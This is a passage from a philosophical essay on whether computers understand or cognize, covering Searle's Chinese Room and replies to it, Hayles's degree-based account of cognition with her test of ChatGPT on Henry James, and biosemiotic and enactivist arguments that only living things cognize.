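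The Stanford Encyclopedia combines this case with the Chinese Room. Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one at a time, and surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each disabled one. Unknown to Otto, Searle operates the artificial neurons by radio. When neighbouring cells stimulate an artificial neuron, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle then follows his program and works switches that make the artificial neuron release chemicals just as the old neuron would have. More and more of Otto's brain comes to depend on Searle, but nobody who knows Otto notices a difference.

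Functionalists think it more plausible that Otto never stops understanding what he says than that he loses his understanding, whether suddenly or gradually. If he lost it all at once, one particular neuron would have to have made the difference, which seems unlikely. If it faded gradually, he would have to go on explaining jokes and insisting that he feels fine while he understood less and less. He could not complain about the loss, because his neurons would have to fire differently for him to do so.

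Searle could agree that Otto still understands. He did not object to the idea that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires. But he would then have to credit Otto's understanding to the physical powers of the artificial neurons and not to the program. That is hard to do here, because the only power anyone has given them is to send the right signals at the right times, and Searle himself works out those times from the program.

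Alternatively, he could say that Otto's understanding fades without his noticing. This is coherent, because a heap of sand can stop being a heap without any single grain making the difference, and some patients with brain damage are unaware of what they have lost. So the case doesn't prove that Otto understands, but denying it means accepting that a person could completely lose understanding with no effect on anything he said or did. The case also gives less support to the claim that a computer that only exchanges text could understand, because Otto's brain remains connected to his eyes, ears and hands.

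In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea that Carver Mead's group built at the California Institute of Technology. The circuits followed the anatomy of a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea, and their output closely resembled that of the real organs, although they contained no neurochemicals. The devices responded to real light and sound, so Searle could not dismiss them as mere simulations. But they performed only the early stages of seeing and hearing, and the Churchlands did not claim that the artificial retina could see.

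### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland thought Searle had mistaken a failure of imagination for a fact about machines. They illustrated this with a similar argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An imaginary critic tells Maxwell that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor sufficient for it. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor sufficient for it.

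As a demonstration, a man waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves and should therefore produce light, but the room stays pitch dark. The critic takes this to refute the theory. The magnet does produce waves of the same basic kind as light, but their frequency is too low, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for human eyes to detect.

The Churchlands used this argument against Searle's third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, which they thought was "carrying 90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. They said the axiom might be true, but that Searle was in no position to know it.

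Searle replied that the comparison with light fails because light has a causal explanation and formal symbols have no causal powers. A symbol, as a symbol, can only bring about the next step of the program. A real computer has physical effects, such as heat and humming, and Searle accepted that his argument did not rule out its giving off consciousness in the same way. But that consciousness would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI.

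This answer treats two claims about hardware as one. Functionalists say it doesn't matter which material runs the program, but this doesn't imply that the program could do anything without being run. Engineers can build a bridge from steel or stone, but they have to build it before it can carry traffic. The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Damper discusses, argued that something counts as a program only if it can run on a real machine. He described serious AI as a theory about which causal powers a mind needs, so serious AI and Searle's view are rival answers to the same question.

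The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but for different reasons. Programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules had proved slow at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects, and the Churchlands concluded that these programs were organised in the wrong way. They expected more from neural networks. They answered Searle's example of the Chinese gym by saying that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the whole brain does.

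They also calculated how big the gym would have to be. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with an average of more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections each. A simulation with one person for each neuron and one child for each connection would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody assembled it, the Churchlands thought the default assumption should be that it would think, but they admitted that their theory of the brain might be wrong.

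The luminous room shows at most that Searle hasn't established his axiom, not that the axiom is false. Physicists accepted Maxwell's theory because they found that electromagnetic waves behave just as light does. Functionalists have no comparable results about computation and meaning, so they can ask Searle to wait for more research but can't yet say how it will turn out.

### What people attribute to one another

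People judge whether others understand Chinese by what they say and do. According to the other minds reply, a computer that passes the same tests should also be judged to understand it. The reply questions whether Searle is entitled to assume that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, since the room's answers are excellent evidence of understanding by ordinary standards.

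Searle answered that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just running a program and producing the right output, because a system could do both without understanding. This argument is circular when used against someone who doubts that the room lacks understanding. It works better against the view that understanding is just behaviour, since an actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without being in pain.

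Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it, as long as nobody knew how it worked. He thought people would withdraw the attribution once they learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the case of someone who discovers, after a lifelong relationship, that their spouse has a computer for a brain. It is far from obvious that this person should conclude their spouse had never understood them.

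Another objection applies to Searle's later view, which ties understanding to consciousness. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that looks and behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If understanding requires consciousness, a zombie understands nothing, even though it can tell jokes and follow directions as well as anyone. Nobody could then tell which of their friends really understood English. Natural selection could not have favoured real understanding either, because predators and mates would have responded to zombies just as they did to conscious humans.

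Searle could reply that evolution selected brains for what they enabled animals to do, and that the way brains do this happens to involve consciousness. Similarly, selection for speed produced legs and not wheels, although wheels are faster on a road. This would explain how conscious understanding evolved, but it also implies that something without understanding could do everything that understanding does for people.

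It is also unclear whether consciousness determines what someone has understood. Suppose you ask a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she answers "12". Her brain has processed your question normally, but she consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If consciousness determines what she understood, as Searle's later view seems to require, she misunderstood the question and answered it correctly anyway. Functionalists would say that she understood the question, because her brain processed it normally, and had a strange experience.

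Functionalists can also answer Searle's question about what people attribute to one another. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright sets aside the feeling of understanding and proposes that to understand is to use information-processing structures functionally comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain. This standard is stricter than a test of behaviour, because a machine could give the right answers with the wrong structures. Wright argues that language models have some of the right structures and lack others. As he reads Searle, the rules used by the man in the room convert one string of symbols directly into another, whereas a language model relies on an internal map that places words with related meanings close together.

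Searle would object that this definition assumes functionalism, and that a map of symbols is just more syntax, which the man could use without understanding it. Wright's definition therefore doesn't refute Searle, but it connects whether a machine understands to evidence about what happens inside it. Under Searle's argument, such evidence is irrelevant for anything said to understand only because of its program.

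### How philosophers divide

In October 2020, Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,031 of them answered the question about the Chinese Room. About 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, and 18 per cent the view that it does. The remaining 15 per cent gave some other answer. The survey took place two years before the release of ChatGPT. The 2009 survey didn't include a question about the room, so the figures don't show whether opinion was changing.

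The options were "understands" and "doesn't understand", which left respondents to decide whether they were judging the man, the system or a virtual mind. Someone who thinks the room doesn't understand may still reject Searle's argument, as the Churchlands do. Others think a computer would need a robot body with cameras and arms before its words could mean anything to it. The 67 per cent therefore includes people who think some other computer could understand.

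Other answers in the survey suggest there are many such people. About 33 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, nearly twice the share who thought the room understands. Only 3 per cent thought some AI systems of the time were conscious, but 39 per cent thought some future ones would be, while 27 per cent rejected this. These questions were about consciousness, and a philosopher could consistently answer differently about understanding. But the results don't support treating the verdict on the room as a rejection of thinking machines in general.

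## Hayles's case that cognition is a spectrum that includes computers

Searle and the functionalists disagree about what understanding requires, but both start with human understanding and ask whether a machine could have it too. Hayles came to start instead with the simplest things that respond to information, such as bacteria, and ask what they share with people and computers. She developed this position between 2009 and 2025, and some things she counted as cognizers early on would fail her later tests.

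### A room that knows Chinese

In her 2009 essay for the National Humanities Center, Hayles borrowed the philosopher Andy Clark's distinction between BRAINBOUND, the view that cognition happens entirely inside the head, and EXTENDED, the view that it can include things outside. When someone multiplies 47 by 86 on paper, for example, the arithmetic happens only in the brain under BRAINBOUND but includes the pencil marks under EXTENDED.

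Hayles applied the second view to the Chinese Room. She treated the man, the rule book and the baskets of symbols as one cognitive system, which she said can "know" Chinese "at least in a behavioral sense". This sounds like the systems reply, and a scholar who commented on the essay asked her how it differed. Defenders of the systems reply usually claim that the room understands Chinese in the ordinary sense, whereas Hayles was changing what it means to know Chinese. She argued that self-aware consciousness is no longer an adequate measure of what a system knows once some of its parts aren't human.

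Hayles also set out minimum conditions for cognition: a flow of information, embodied processes that interpret it, and contexts that support the interpretation. By this standard, the rule book and the basket were both cognizers. Even the slot in the door was one, because it received characters, let them in or out, and created a context through its shape and position. But the slot would treat any piece of paper the same way, whatever was written on it. Another commenter, Abe Geil, objected that "cognition" could cover so many things only because the word now meant much less.

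Hayles also made the bolder claim that syntax can give rise to semantics. Brains understand, even though the neurons in them fire without understanding anything. Hayles attributed this to loops that feed a process's output back in as its input, and she thought that operations on symbols could produce meaning in the same way if they were complex enough. Searle attributed the brain's understanding to the biology of its neurons, and the example of the brain doesn't show that loops of symbols would be enough.

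In her replies to the comments, Hayles asked what purposes the EXTENDED and BRAINBOUND models had each served in their own historical periods, and declined to say that EXTENDED was true and BRAINBOUND false. That is a reasonable question for a literary scholar, but it hardly affects Searle's claim about computers.

### Cognition without consciousness

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defined cognition in terms of interpretation and meaning. In the first chapter, *Nonconscious Cognitions*, she distinguished cognition from conscious thinking and argued that every living thing and many technical systems have some degree of cognition.

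Hayles linked human and machine cognition through the idea of nonconscious cognition. It detects patterns quickly, combines signals from the body into a coherent sense of that body, and makes sights and sounds fit together in time and space. Perhaps most importantly, it filters the information reaching the brain so that consciousness isn't overwhelmed. In an interview with Damiani (2025), *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles compared it to someone pulling at the sleeve of consciousness, which sometimes listens and sometimes doesn't. It differs from Freud's unconscious, which forms out of material that consciousness has repressed, because it evolved before consciousness. Hayles wrote in *My First Book and Where It Led* (2025) that the crucial lesson of this research was that a creature can have cognitive abilities without being conscious.

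Computers do similar jobs. They process information faster than consciousness can, find patterns in it, and spare people from streams of data too large for any brain. Some also monitor their own condition. Hayles does not claim that they do these things the way brains do. She rejects the theory that brains work by manipulating symbols, for which she sees little evidence, so her argument doesn't depend on brains being computers. She also distances herself from versions of functionalism that hold that the physical process doesn't matter as long as the results are the same.

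Hayles uses choice to separate cognizers from other useful objects, such as a kitchen sieve, which also filters. *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (Punday, 2018), a review of *Unthought*, quotes her explanation that choice means "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action" and doesn't imply free will. A tree chooses in this sense when it follows a program in its genes and moves its leaves to catch more sun, but a glacier can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley. Hayles therefore counts all living things and many technical systems as cognizers, but not glaciers or other material processes. This exclusion separates her view from panpsychism, which finds mind in all matter. The journal's introduction to *Bacteria to AI* (Larsen, 2026), a review of her latest book, nevertheless describes her view of cognition as panpsychic.

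The tree and the glacier both obey the laws of physics, and the glacier would also have moved differently on a different slope. A more convincing difference is that the tree can make a mistake. If it turns its leaves away from the light, it gets too little energy, whereas no path would be a mistake for the glacier. Hayles later made the possibility of error central to her account of interpretation.

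*Unthought* also introduced cognitive assemblages, which are shifting networks of people and machines in which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. One example is a military drone, which keeps itself level while a pilot steers it and whose network can include commanders and lawyers. Another is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds, too fast for people to step in. These examples matter to Hayles's case because she thinks a computer can be a cognizer without being autonomous, and that it can get its purposes from the people it works with. Her opponents in biosemiotics deny that this is enough.

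### What a poem generator knows

In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2018), Hayles argued that computers are cognizers, and that their cognition ranges from minimal in simple programs to much more sophisticated in networked systems with powerful sensors. Her first example, near the bottom of that range, was "Taroko Gorge", a poem generator that Nick Montfort wrote after visiting a gorge in Taiwan. The program contains lists of words sorted by grammatical role, with nouns such as "slopes" and "crags" and verbs such as "dream" and "dwell". It fills the slots in each line with randomly chosen words and scrolls the lines down the screen endlessly.

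Hayles granted that the program understands nothing about the meanings of these words, but she thought it a mistake to say, as Searle would, that it only matches patterns. She described it as knowing which category of word goes in which slot, how the randomizer works, what colours to display, and how fast the lines should scroll. She also held that the computer believes the screen will respond to its commands, desires to fulfil the functions that the program specifies, and intends to carry out the routines in the code.

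The ordinary senses of these words don't fit. If someone unplugs the monitor, the program keeps issuing commands as before, and nothing in it corresponds to discovering that its belief was false. Hayles had described thinner senses in *Unthought*, drawing on the Slovak biologist Ladislav Kováč, who treats a mutation in a bacterium as a new "belief" about its environment, which becomes "knowledge" if the bacterium survives. A computer might have beliefs in roughly this sense, although a false belief may kill a bacterium but doesn't harm a poem generator. But Searle never denied that computers have beliefs of this kind.

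The poem's later history fits Hayles's case less well. Scott Rettberg kept Montfort's code, replaced the vocabulary with his own, and called the result "Tokyo Garage". It produced lines such as "zombies contaminate the processor". The program's grammatical categories and its procedure for choosing words did not change, so the original program had never known anything about gorges, even if it knew something else. This makes the poem a strong illustration of what Searle means by syntax without semantics.

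Hayles made the same concession about a more elaborate work, "Sea and Spar Between", in which Montfort and the poet Stephanie Strickland combined the language of *Moby-Dick* with that of Emily Dickinson's poems. It has about 225 trillion possible stanzas. The program can count syllables, form compound words and find the stanza at a position the reader requests, but it doesn't know what any of the words mean. So in 2018 Hayles was claiming that a computer can be a cognizer without understanding the language it produces, but she still had to explain what kind of meaning it did have.

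### From logic gates to choices

Hayles drew part of her explanation from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. In a published dialogue, *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), she applied this idea to the "if/else" command found in most programs. A navigation program might contain the rule "If the road ahead is closed, find another route; else continue." Hayles argued that such a decision anticipates the consequences of each option, and that this makes it meaningful for the system.

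Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, built the case from the hardware up. A computer's most basic information-processing parts are logic gates, which turn electrical inputs, treated as 1s and 0s, into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Layers of code above the gates translate a user's commands into inputs for the gates and translate the gates' outputs into results for the user.

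Hayles holds that interpretation requires at least two options and some possibility of choosing the wrong one, and the gates have no options. Her example is a predator that misreads a bird pretending to have a broken wing and chases it away from the nest, after which the bird flies off. Gates do occasionally go wrong, for instance when a cosmic ray turns a 0 into a 1, but Hayles accepts that such faults come from outside and leave the gates deterministic. So she looks for interpretation in programs that combine very many gate operations and receive unpredictable inputs.

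Programmers can also introduce unpredictability on purpose. One method is recursion, in which a program's outputs become its inputs, so a learning system can change how it weighs the next round of evidence. Another is to use arbitrary numbers, perhaps from the computer's clock. The Swedish artists Johannes Heldén and Håkan Jonson wrote a program that produces variations on Heldén's poetry using several data sets, including the number of cups of coffee per episode of *Twin Peaks*.

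Randomness alone doesn't amount to interpretation, because a tossed coin has two possible outcomes but neither can be a mistake. Hayles's better example is a program that needs a result from a subroutine and, to save time, guesses it and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the program goes back and repeats the calculation. This involves options, a selection, a mistake and a correction, all in a deterministic machine. A sceptic can point out that the engineers decided what would count as a mistake, and Hayles agrees that the purposes come from people.

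Evolution gave organisms the goals of surviving and reproducing. In computers, design and purpose take the place of those goals, which Hayles calls the First Great Inversion. The Second Great Inversion concerns the order in which abilities appeared. Living things had to cope with unpredictable surroundings from the start, and humans developed abstract symbols only much later. Computers started with symbolic logic in their gates and have been moving towards flexibility since. This fits the history of computing fairly well, since machines could do long division decades before they could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Hayles's example of this progress is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three hours it played like a beginner, and after 70 hours it could beat an earlier champion program by 100 games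 to 0.

Hayles then asked what a computer's umwelt is, because she thought Searle's question of whether it understands as a person would took the human case as the standard. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "umwelt" for the world as a particular organism can sense and act on it. Hayles compared the computer with her own body, which can wake her within a minute or two of five in the morning without an alarm. Her conscious mind is asleep and can't be counting the minutes, so the information about the time must be somewhere else in her body. Likewise, a computer has information about how many clock cycles an operation has taken, how its layers of code fit together, and perhaps how to detect and delete a virus, though no single part needs to have all of it.

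A computer with sensors has information about its surroundings too. Hayles's main example is a vision system that Qureshi and colleagues described in 2005, for docking a robotic spacecraft with a free-flying satellite. It works in four steps:

1. It estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images.
2. It builds a symbolic description of the scene, using information about the context.
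3. It interprets the scene with the help of stored knowledge about how such scenes change, which also allows it to check what the vision system has found.
4. It plans how to reach its current goal, and the ability to plan lets it handle situations that nobody foresaw.

The docking system is a much stronger case than "Taroko Gorge". Nothing happens to the poem generator if "crags" has no connection to crags, but the docking system misses the satellite if its symbols don't correspond to it. Hayles overstates the evidence when she writes that the researchers "make clear" that the system has an umwelt, which she describes as an "experiential horizon". The description she quotes uses the terms "cognitive module" and "knowledge" but doesn't mention experience. Calling a module cognitive doesn't show that it is, so her case depends on what the system does. Searle would answer, as he did about robots,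 that the cameras only supply more symbols.

### Five criteria for cognition

Hayles's book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) puts all living things and some forms of AI into a single framework. In *Modes of Cognition*, her 2025 essay on language models, she makes her definition of cognition more precise. An organism's behaviour must meet all five of her SIRAL criteria to count as cognitive: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning.

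Sensing means receiving information from the environment, as even a bacterium must do to stay alive. As an example of interpreting, Hayles cites a 1959 study, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. It found that the signals leaving the eye are already highly organised, rather than a copy of the light that falls on it, so some selection has taken place that could be mistaken.

The requirement that responses be flexible excludes automatic reactions, but some reactions are less automatic than they look. In Costa Rica, Karen Warkentin bumped into a clutch of tree frog eggs and saw a few embryos quickly hatch. She and her colleagues then kept eggs in cages with snakes, and saw embryos burst out of eggs already in a snake's mouth.

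Plants provide Hayles's most surprising examples of anticipation and learning. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night towards where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for a few days without sunlight. Monica Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped mimosa plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed. The plants learned to stop folding them, and those trained in low light still remembered after a month undisturbed in bright light. Gagliano also reported that pea plants could learn to associate a fan with light. That result is less secure because another researcher failed to reproduce it, though Gagliano's team replied that the lighting had been different.

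Hayles also tests the criteria on a case that should fail them. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of frogs and put paper soaked in acid on their bellies. Each frog tried to wipe off the acid with one leg and, if Pflüger cut off that leg, used the other. Hayles concludes that the frogs sensed, interpreted and responded, but that the response was inflexible and involved no anticipation or learning, so it wasn't cognition. But switching legs looks rather flexible, so her conclusion is safer if it depends on the lack of anticipation and learning.

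These criteria are much stricter than the 2009 conditions. The slot in the door of the Chinese Room doesn't anticipate or learn, so it no longer counts as a cognizer, and neither do the basket and the rule book. "Taroko Gorge" seems to fail as well, because the lines it has already displayed don't affect how it chooses the next one. If Hayles applied SIRAL consistently to machines, she would have to remove the simple programs at the bottom of her 2018 spectrum, but she would have good reason to keep AlphaGo Zero.

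### Applying the criteria to language models

Hayles concludes that language models meet a modified version of the criteria, in which the main change is to sensing. A language model can't sense its physical surroundings, which are buildings full of servers. Hayles says it instead senses a "conceptual" environment, made up of the representations it has built from the human writing in its training data.

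The other criteria need less adjustment. A model interprets through networks of correlations between words, in which "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". Its responses vary with the context, and they vary even when a user repeats the same prompt. It also anticipates how people will react, the ability Hayles finds most striking. For instance, if someone leaves their glasses behind and a friend moves them, a model can work out where the owner will wrongly believe they are. Finally, a model learns its command of language through training.

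Hayles's version of sensing is strange because the model's representations are part of the model, whereas an organism's environment exists outside and independently of it. Using those representations is more like remembering than sensing. It would be simpler to say that a model senses its prompt, which comes from outside and can contain anything. That would make the first criterion very easy to meet, since a pocket calculator senses key presses in the same way, though the calculator still wouldn't learn.

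Flexibility also needs better evidence than different answers to a repeated prompt. Those differences come largely from a random choice among likely words, and rolling dice also gives varied results. A model's sensitivity to context is better evidence, because a small change in a question can properly change the whole answer.

The criterion of learning raises the question of when the learning happens. A mimosa learns throughout the life in which it responds, but a language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it, and its weights normally stay fixed afterward. Hayles notes that the models she discusses forget a conversation when the session ends. They can still pick up a new rule from a few examples within a conversation, and many chatbots now store notes between sessions. The technology changes quickly, and Hayles told Damiani that parts of *Bacteria to AI* were already obsolete.

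Hayles doesn't think that meeting the criteria makes a language model like a person. It has no body, emotions, desires or preferences, and although she attributes "a kind of awareness" to it, she prefers not to call this consciousness. She also says it has a model of language but not of the world, and therefore makes mistakes about physical things, such as the weight of a stack of coins. This is hard to reconcile with what she says about anticipation, because a system that can predict where someone will look for their glasses seems to have a model of at least a small part of the world.

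### ChatGPT reads Henry James

In October 2024, Hayles questioned ChatGPT 3.5 in several sessions about Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896). In the story, a novelist named Hugh Vereker tells a young critic that a hidden idea runs through all his books, like a complex pattern in a Persian carpet. The critic's rival, George Corvick, announces that he has found it but dies soon after his wedding. His widow, who apparently knows the secret, also dies, and her second husband has never heard of it. Neither the critic nor the reader ever learns what the idea was.

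Hayles chose the story partly because critics have never agreed about what it means. She also saw it as an analogy for a language model's relation to selfhood. Human writing is full of the experience of having a self, which a model can detect but, in her view, doesn't share. Selfhood is to the model like the figure in the carpet, a pattern that would explain a great deal to anyone who could see it from the inside.

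At the start of one session, ChatGPT called the young critic Hugh Vereker, which is the novelist's name, and wrote that the story never names the novelist. Hayles suggests that "unnamed", the word scholars use for the critic, caused the error by acting as a kind of name. This is a guess, and the model may have mixed up the two characters. When she asked why Corvick succeeded where the critic had failed, ChatGPT cited his "fresh perspective" and "open mind". Hayles admits that the text contains little evidence for this, and thinks the model was applying a general lesson from elsewhere.

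Other answers impressed Hayles more. She asked whether the secret might be a joke by James, and the model replied that the story could be a "playful commentary" on literary criticism and gave three ways of reading it as one. She notes that this wording softened her suggestion. When she asked what the story had to do with the human sense of self, the model made four points, including that the critic's view of himself depends on what others think of him. She writes that she would easily have given a student an A for this answer, and that it shows "beyond doubt" how extensively language models have modelled human motives and desires.

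Her observation about "playful commentary" is typical of close reading, a method of literary criticism that assumes a writer chose each word for a reason. Yet in an interview with Damiani published a month before the essay, Hayles said that language models call close reading into question because they produce probable words rather than precise ones. If she is right, the softer wording may have no significance.

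The grade is better evidence, but it is still one reader's opinion of a few answers, with nothing to compare them to. Hayles knew the web had plenty of criticism of the story, so she tried to ask questions that it wouldn't answer directly, but she couldn't check what the training data contained. An A also measures the quality of the answer, and Searle allowed from the beginning that his room's answers might be perfect. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model then, so its confusion over the names is a poor guide to what current models can do.

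Hayles's main target is the "stochastic parrots" paper. She argues that a system using only next-word probability couldn't construct a rational argument or write working code, and language models do both. A language model does produce text by predicting one token after another, but to conclude from this that it can't reason is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner described. To give the right probability to the next line of a proof, a model may have to keep track of what the proof has already established, and Hayles's account of networks of correlation and inference roughly describes how it could do so.

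She also rejects an assumption she attributes to the paper, that words can have meaning only through a connection with real-world objects. She argues that words also get meaning from their associations with other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries. People do learn meanings from dictionaries, but they already know what many of the words in the definitions refer to. She needs a further argument to show that associations would be enough for a system that started with nothing else.

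### The argument step by step

Hayles's case, as it stands after 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognition is a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. (Definition)
2. To interpret is to select among options when the selection could be wrong, which requires neither consciousness nor free will. (Definition)
3. What something means to a system lies in the difference it makes to what the system does towards its goals, whether those goals come from evolution or from designers. (Definition)
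4. Anything that senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns is a cognizer, whether or not it is alive. (Definition)
5. Human beings do much of this without consciousness, and some organisms do it without brains. (Fact, although researchers dispute some of the evidence about plants)
6. Some computers, including language models, also do all five things. (Partly fact, but it depends on counting text as an environment that a model can sense)
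7. These abilities are far more developed in some systems than in others. (Fact)
8. Therefore, some computers are cognizers, and cognition comes in degrees.

The conclusion follows without premise 5, which is there to make the definitions reasonable. If much of what people call cognition in themselves happens without consciousness, it seems arbitrary to require consciousness for cognition in everything else.

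Searle could accept most of the facts and reject premise 3. Shape 40 makes a great difference to what the man in the room does next, but it means nothing to him. Hayles would answer that this is only one sense of "meaning". She thinks no set of criteria is the right one, so she asks people to judge hers by their usefulness. They help distinguish a system that can adjust to new circumstances from one that repeats a fixed reaction, which is worth knowing about a chatbot. They are less useful for finding out whether the word "hamburger" means anything to the chatbot, since a mimosa can meet all five criteria without having any words.

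## The case that only living things cognize

Some biologists and philosophers agree with Hayles that plants and bacteria have cognition. They think cognition comes in degrees, but they deny that computers have any. Their reason is that living things have to keep themselves alive, so some things in their surroundings are good or bad for them. Searle also had a biological reason for excluding programs, but his concerned the powers of brains, and bacteria don't have brains.

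### A tree that prepares for winter

Biosemiotics takes its account of meaning from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided the sign into three parts. The representamen is the sign itself, the object is the thing it stands for, and the interpretant is the effect the sign has on whatever responds to it. People often think of a sign as only the first two, a word and the thing it stands for.

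Hayles illustrates this with a deciduous tree. As the temperature drops in autumn, the tree withdraws sap from its branches, and the leaves become fragile and fall. The drop in temperature is the representamen, the withdrawal of sap is the interpretant, and the coming winter is the object. The tree has no concept of winter. It responds this way because autumn cold has reliably come before winter over the history of its species.

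In her later essay on language models, Hayles instead treats the falling of the leaves as the sign. The earlier version is better for her purposes because the tree itself responds to the cold, whereas a passer-by can read fallen leaves as a sign of winter.

Cold also freezes ponds, but a pond, like Hayles's glacier, can't make a mistake, as the tree does if it drops its leaves too early. In *How molecules became signs*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon argues that a molecule's properties alone don't make it a sign, because some process has to interpret it. In *A Biosemiotic Approach to the Question of Meaning*, Hoffmeyer defines a sign, whether natural or cultural in origin, as something that refers to something else.

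The literary scholar Wendy Wheeler wrote that "meaning is always a kind of doing", found in the changes a sign brings about. Hayles adopted much of this account, so she and the biosemioticians disagree mainly about where it applies. A thermostat also responds to cold, by switching on the boiler, and it can respond wrongly if it is next to a lamp. Biosemioticians need to explain why the tree is interpreting a sign and the thermostat isn't.

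### From clockwork to cells

Deacon's explanation in *Incomplete Nature* (2012) begins with constraints. A constraint is anything that reduces the number of states a system can be in, as a dam does for the water behind it. In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth*, Deacon and Koutroufinis (2014) distinguish three kinds of dynamics by what happens to constraints in each.

Homeodynamic systems lose constraints. A gas spreads until it fills its container evenly, and a clock runs down as its spring unwinds. Left alone, such systems eventually stop changing.

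Morphodynamic systems generate constraints. Gentle heat from below passes up through a thin layer of oil, but stronger heat makes the oil circulate in a regular pattern of hexagons, called Bénard cells. The oil's movement forms the hexagons, without a mould. They carry heat away faster, so they help use up the temperature difference that sustains them. They disappear when the heating stops.

Teleodynamic systems preserve their own constraints. All organisms do this, but Deacon's simplest example is a hypothetical chemical system called an autogen, which combines two processes:

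1. Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other from surrounding molecules, and this also yields a by-product.
2. Molecules of the by-product join together into a closed shell, much as the shell of a virus forms.

The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions, and the reactions produce the material for the shell, so each process maintains the conditions the other needs. If the shell breaks open near suitable raw materials, the reactions resume and build a new one, or sometimes several. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) regard the autogen as a proof of principle that a simple form of purpose can arise from chemistry. They describe the model in enough detail for someone to try to build it, and a working autogen would be better evidence than the model.

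Deacon can now distinguish the tree from the thermostat. The tree's response to cold helps preserve the organisation that produced the response. The thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner wants, but this does not help preserve the thermostat.

Deacon and Koutroufinis place every computer yet built or conceived in the homeodynamic group, along with the clock. They reason that mechanical devices could in principle carry out any operation of an electronic computer, and that clockwork could generate new constraints only if its own movements rearranged its gears. Artificial neural networks are a difficult case for this argument. Training changes the weights that determine what a network does next, which is quite like rearranging gears. Deacon could answer that engineers choose the training procedure and decide what counts as an error. But the objection would then be about whose standards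 guide the changes, rather than whether the machine can change itself.

In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon concluded that computation "only transfers extrinsically imposed constraints from substrate to substrate", whereas cognition generates its own constraints. For example, when a railway company decides that children under twelve pay half fare and a programmer writes this rule into a ticket machine's code, the constraint passes from people to code to the voltages in a chip. The Trajectory's *Terrence Deacon*, the summary of a podcast interview, reports that he takes a similar view of language models, calling them a "deep fake" of intelligence because their language is convincing but they have no desires, knowledge or concern for the truth.

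### Sheepdogs and search engines

Wheeler gave two arguments against computers being cognizers in *Expecting the Earth* (2016), both of which Hayles discusses. One is that although people can program a computer to "notice" relations, the noticing comes from the programmer, and without a human's program the computer is an inert collection of materials.

But an ability can belong to a creature even if someone else produced that ability. Breeders selected a sheepdog's instincts to suit farmers, and a shepherd trained it, yet the dog itself knows where the sheep are. Wheeler could reply that the dog also wants food, regardless of the shepherd's plans. That is a better reason for treating dogs and computers differently, but it concerns the dog's needs, not the origin of its skills.

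Wheeler also argues that no machine chooses its inputs, while even the simplest organisms do. She adds that organisms have feeling bodies, grow and reproduce. Hayles answers that networked machines with sensors and actuators do choose their inputs, and this answer is stronger now than when she gave it in 2019. A chatbot with access to a search engine chooses what to look up, which pages to open and when to stop. But opening the wrong page does it no harm, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve.

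### Having something to lose

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that what makes something alive is that it produces itself, which they called autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than factories. Maturana and Varela also held that to live is to cognize, which makes every cell a cognizer.

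Enactivism, which Varela helped to found, treats cognition as something organisms do in keeping themselves going, rather than as the processing of representations. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) summarises the enactivist view that meaning comes from an organism's need to maintain itself as a physical, metabolic system. Sugar is food only for something that has to eat. Applied to computers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

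1. Something has meaning for a system only if it can be good or bad for that system.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system only if it has to keep acting to stay in existence.
3. No present-day computer has to do this.
4. Therefore, nothing has meaning for any present-day computer.

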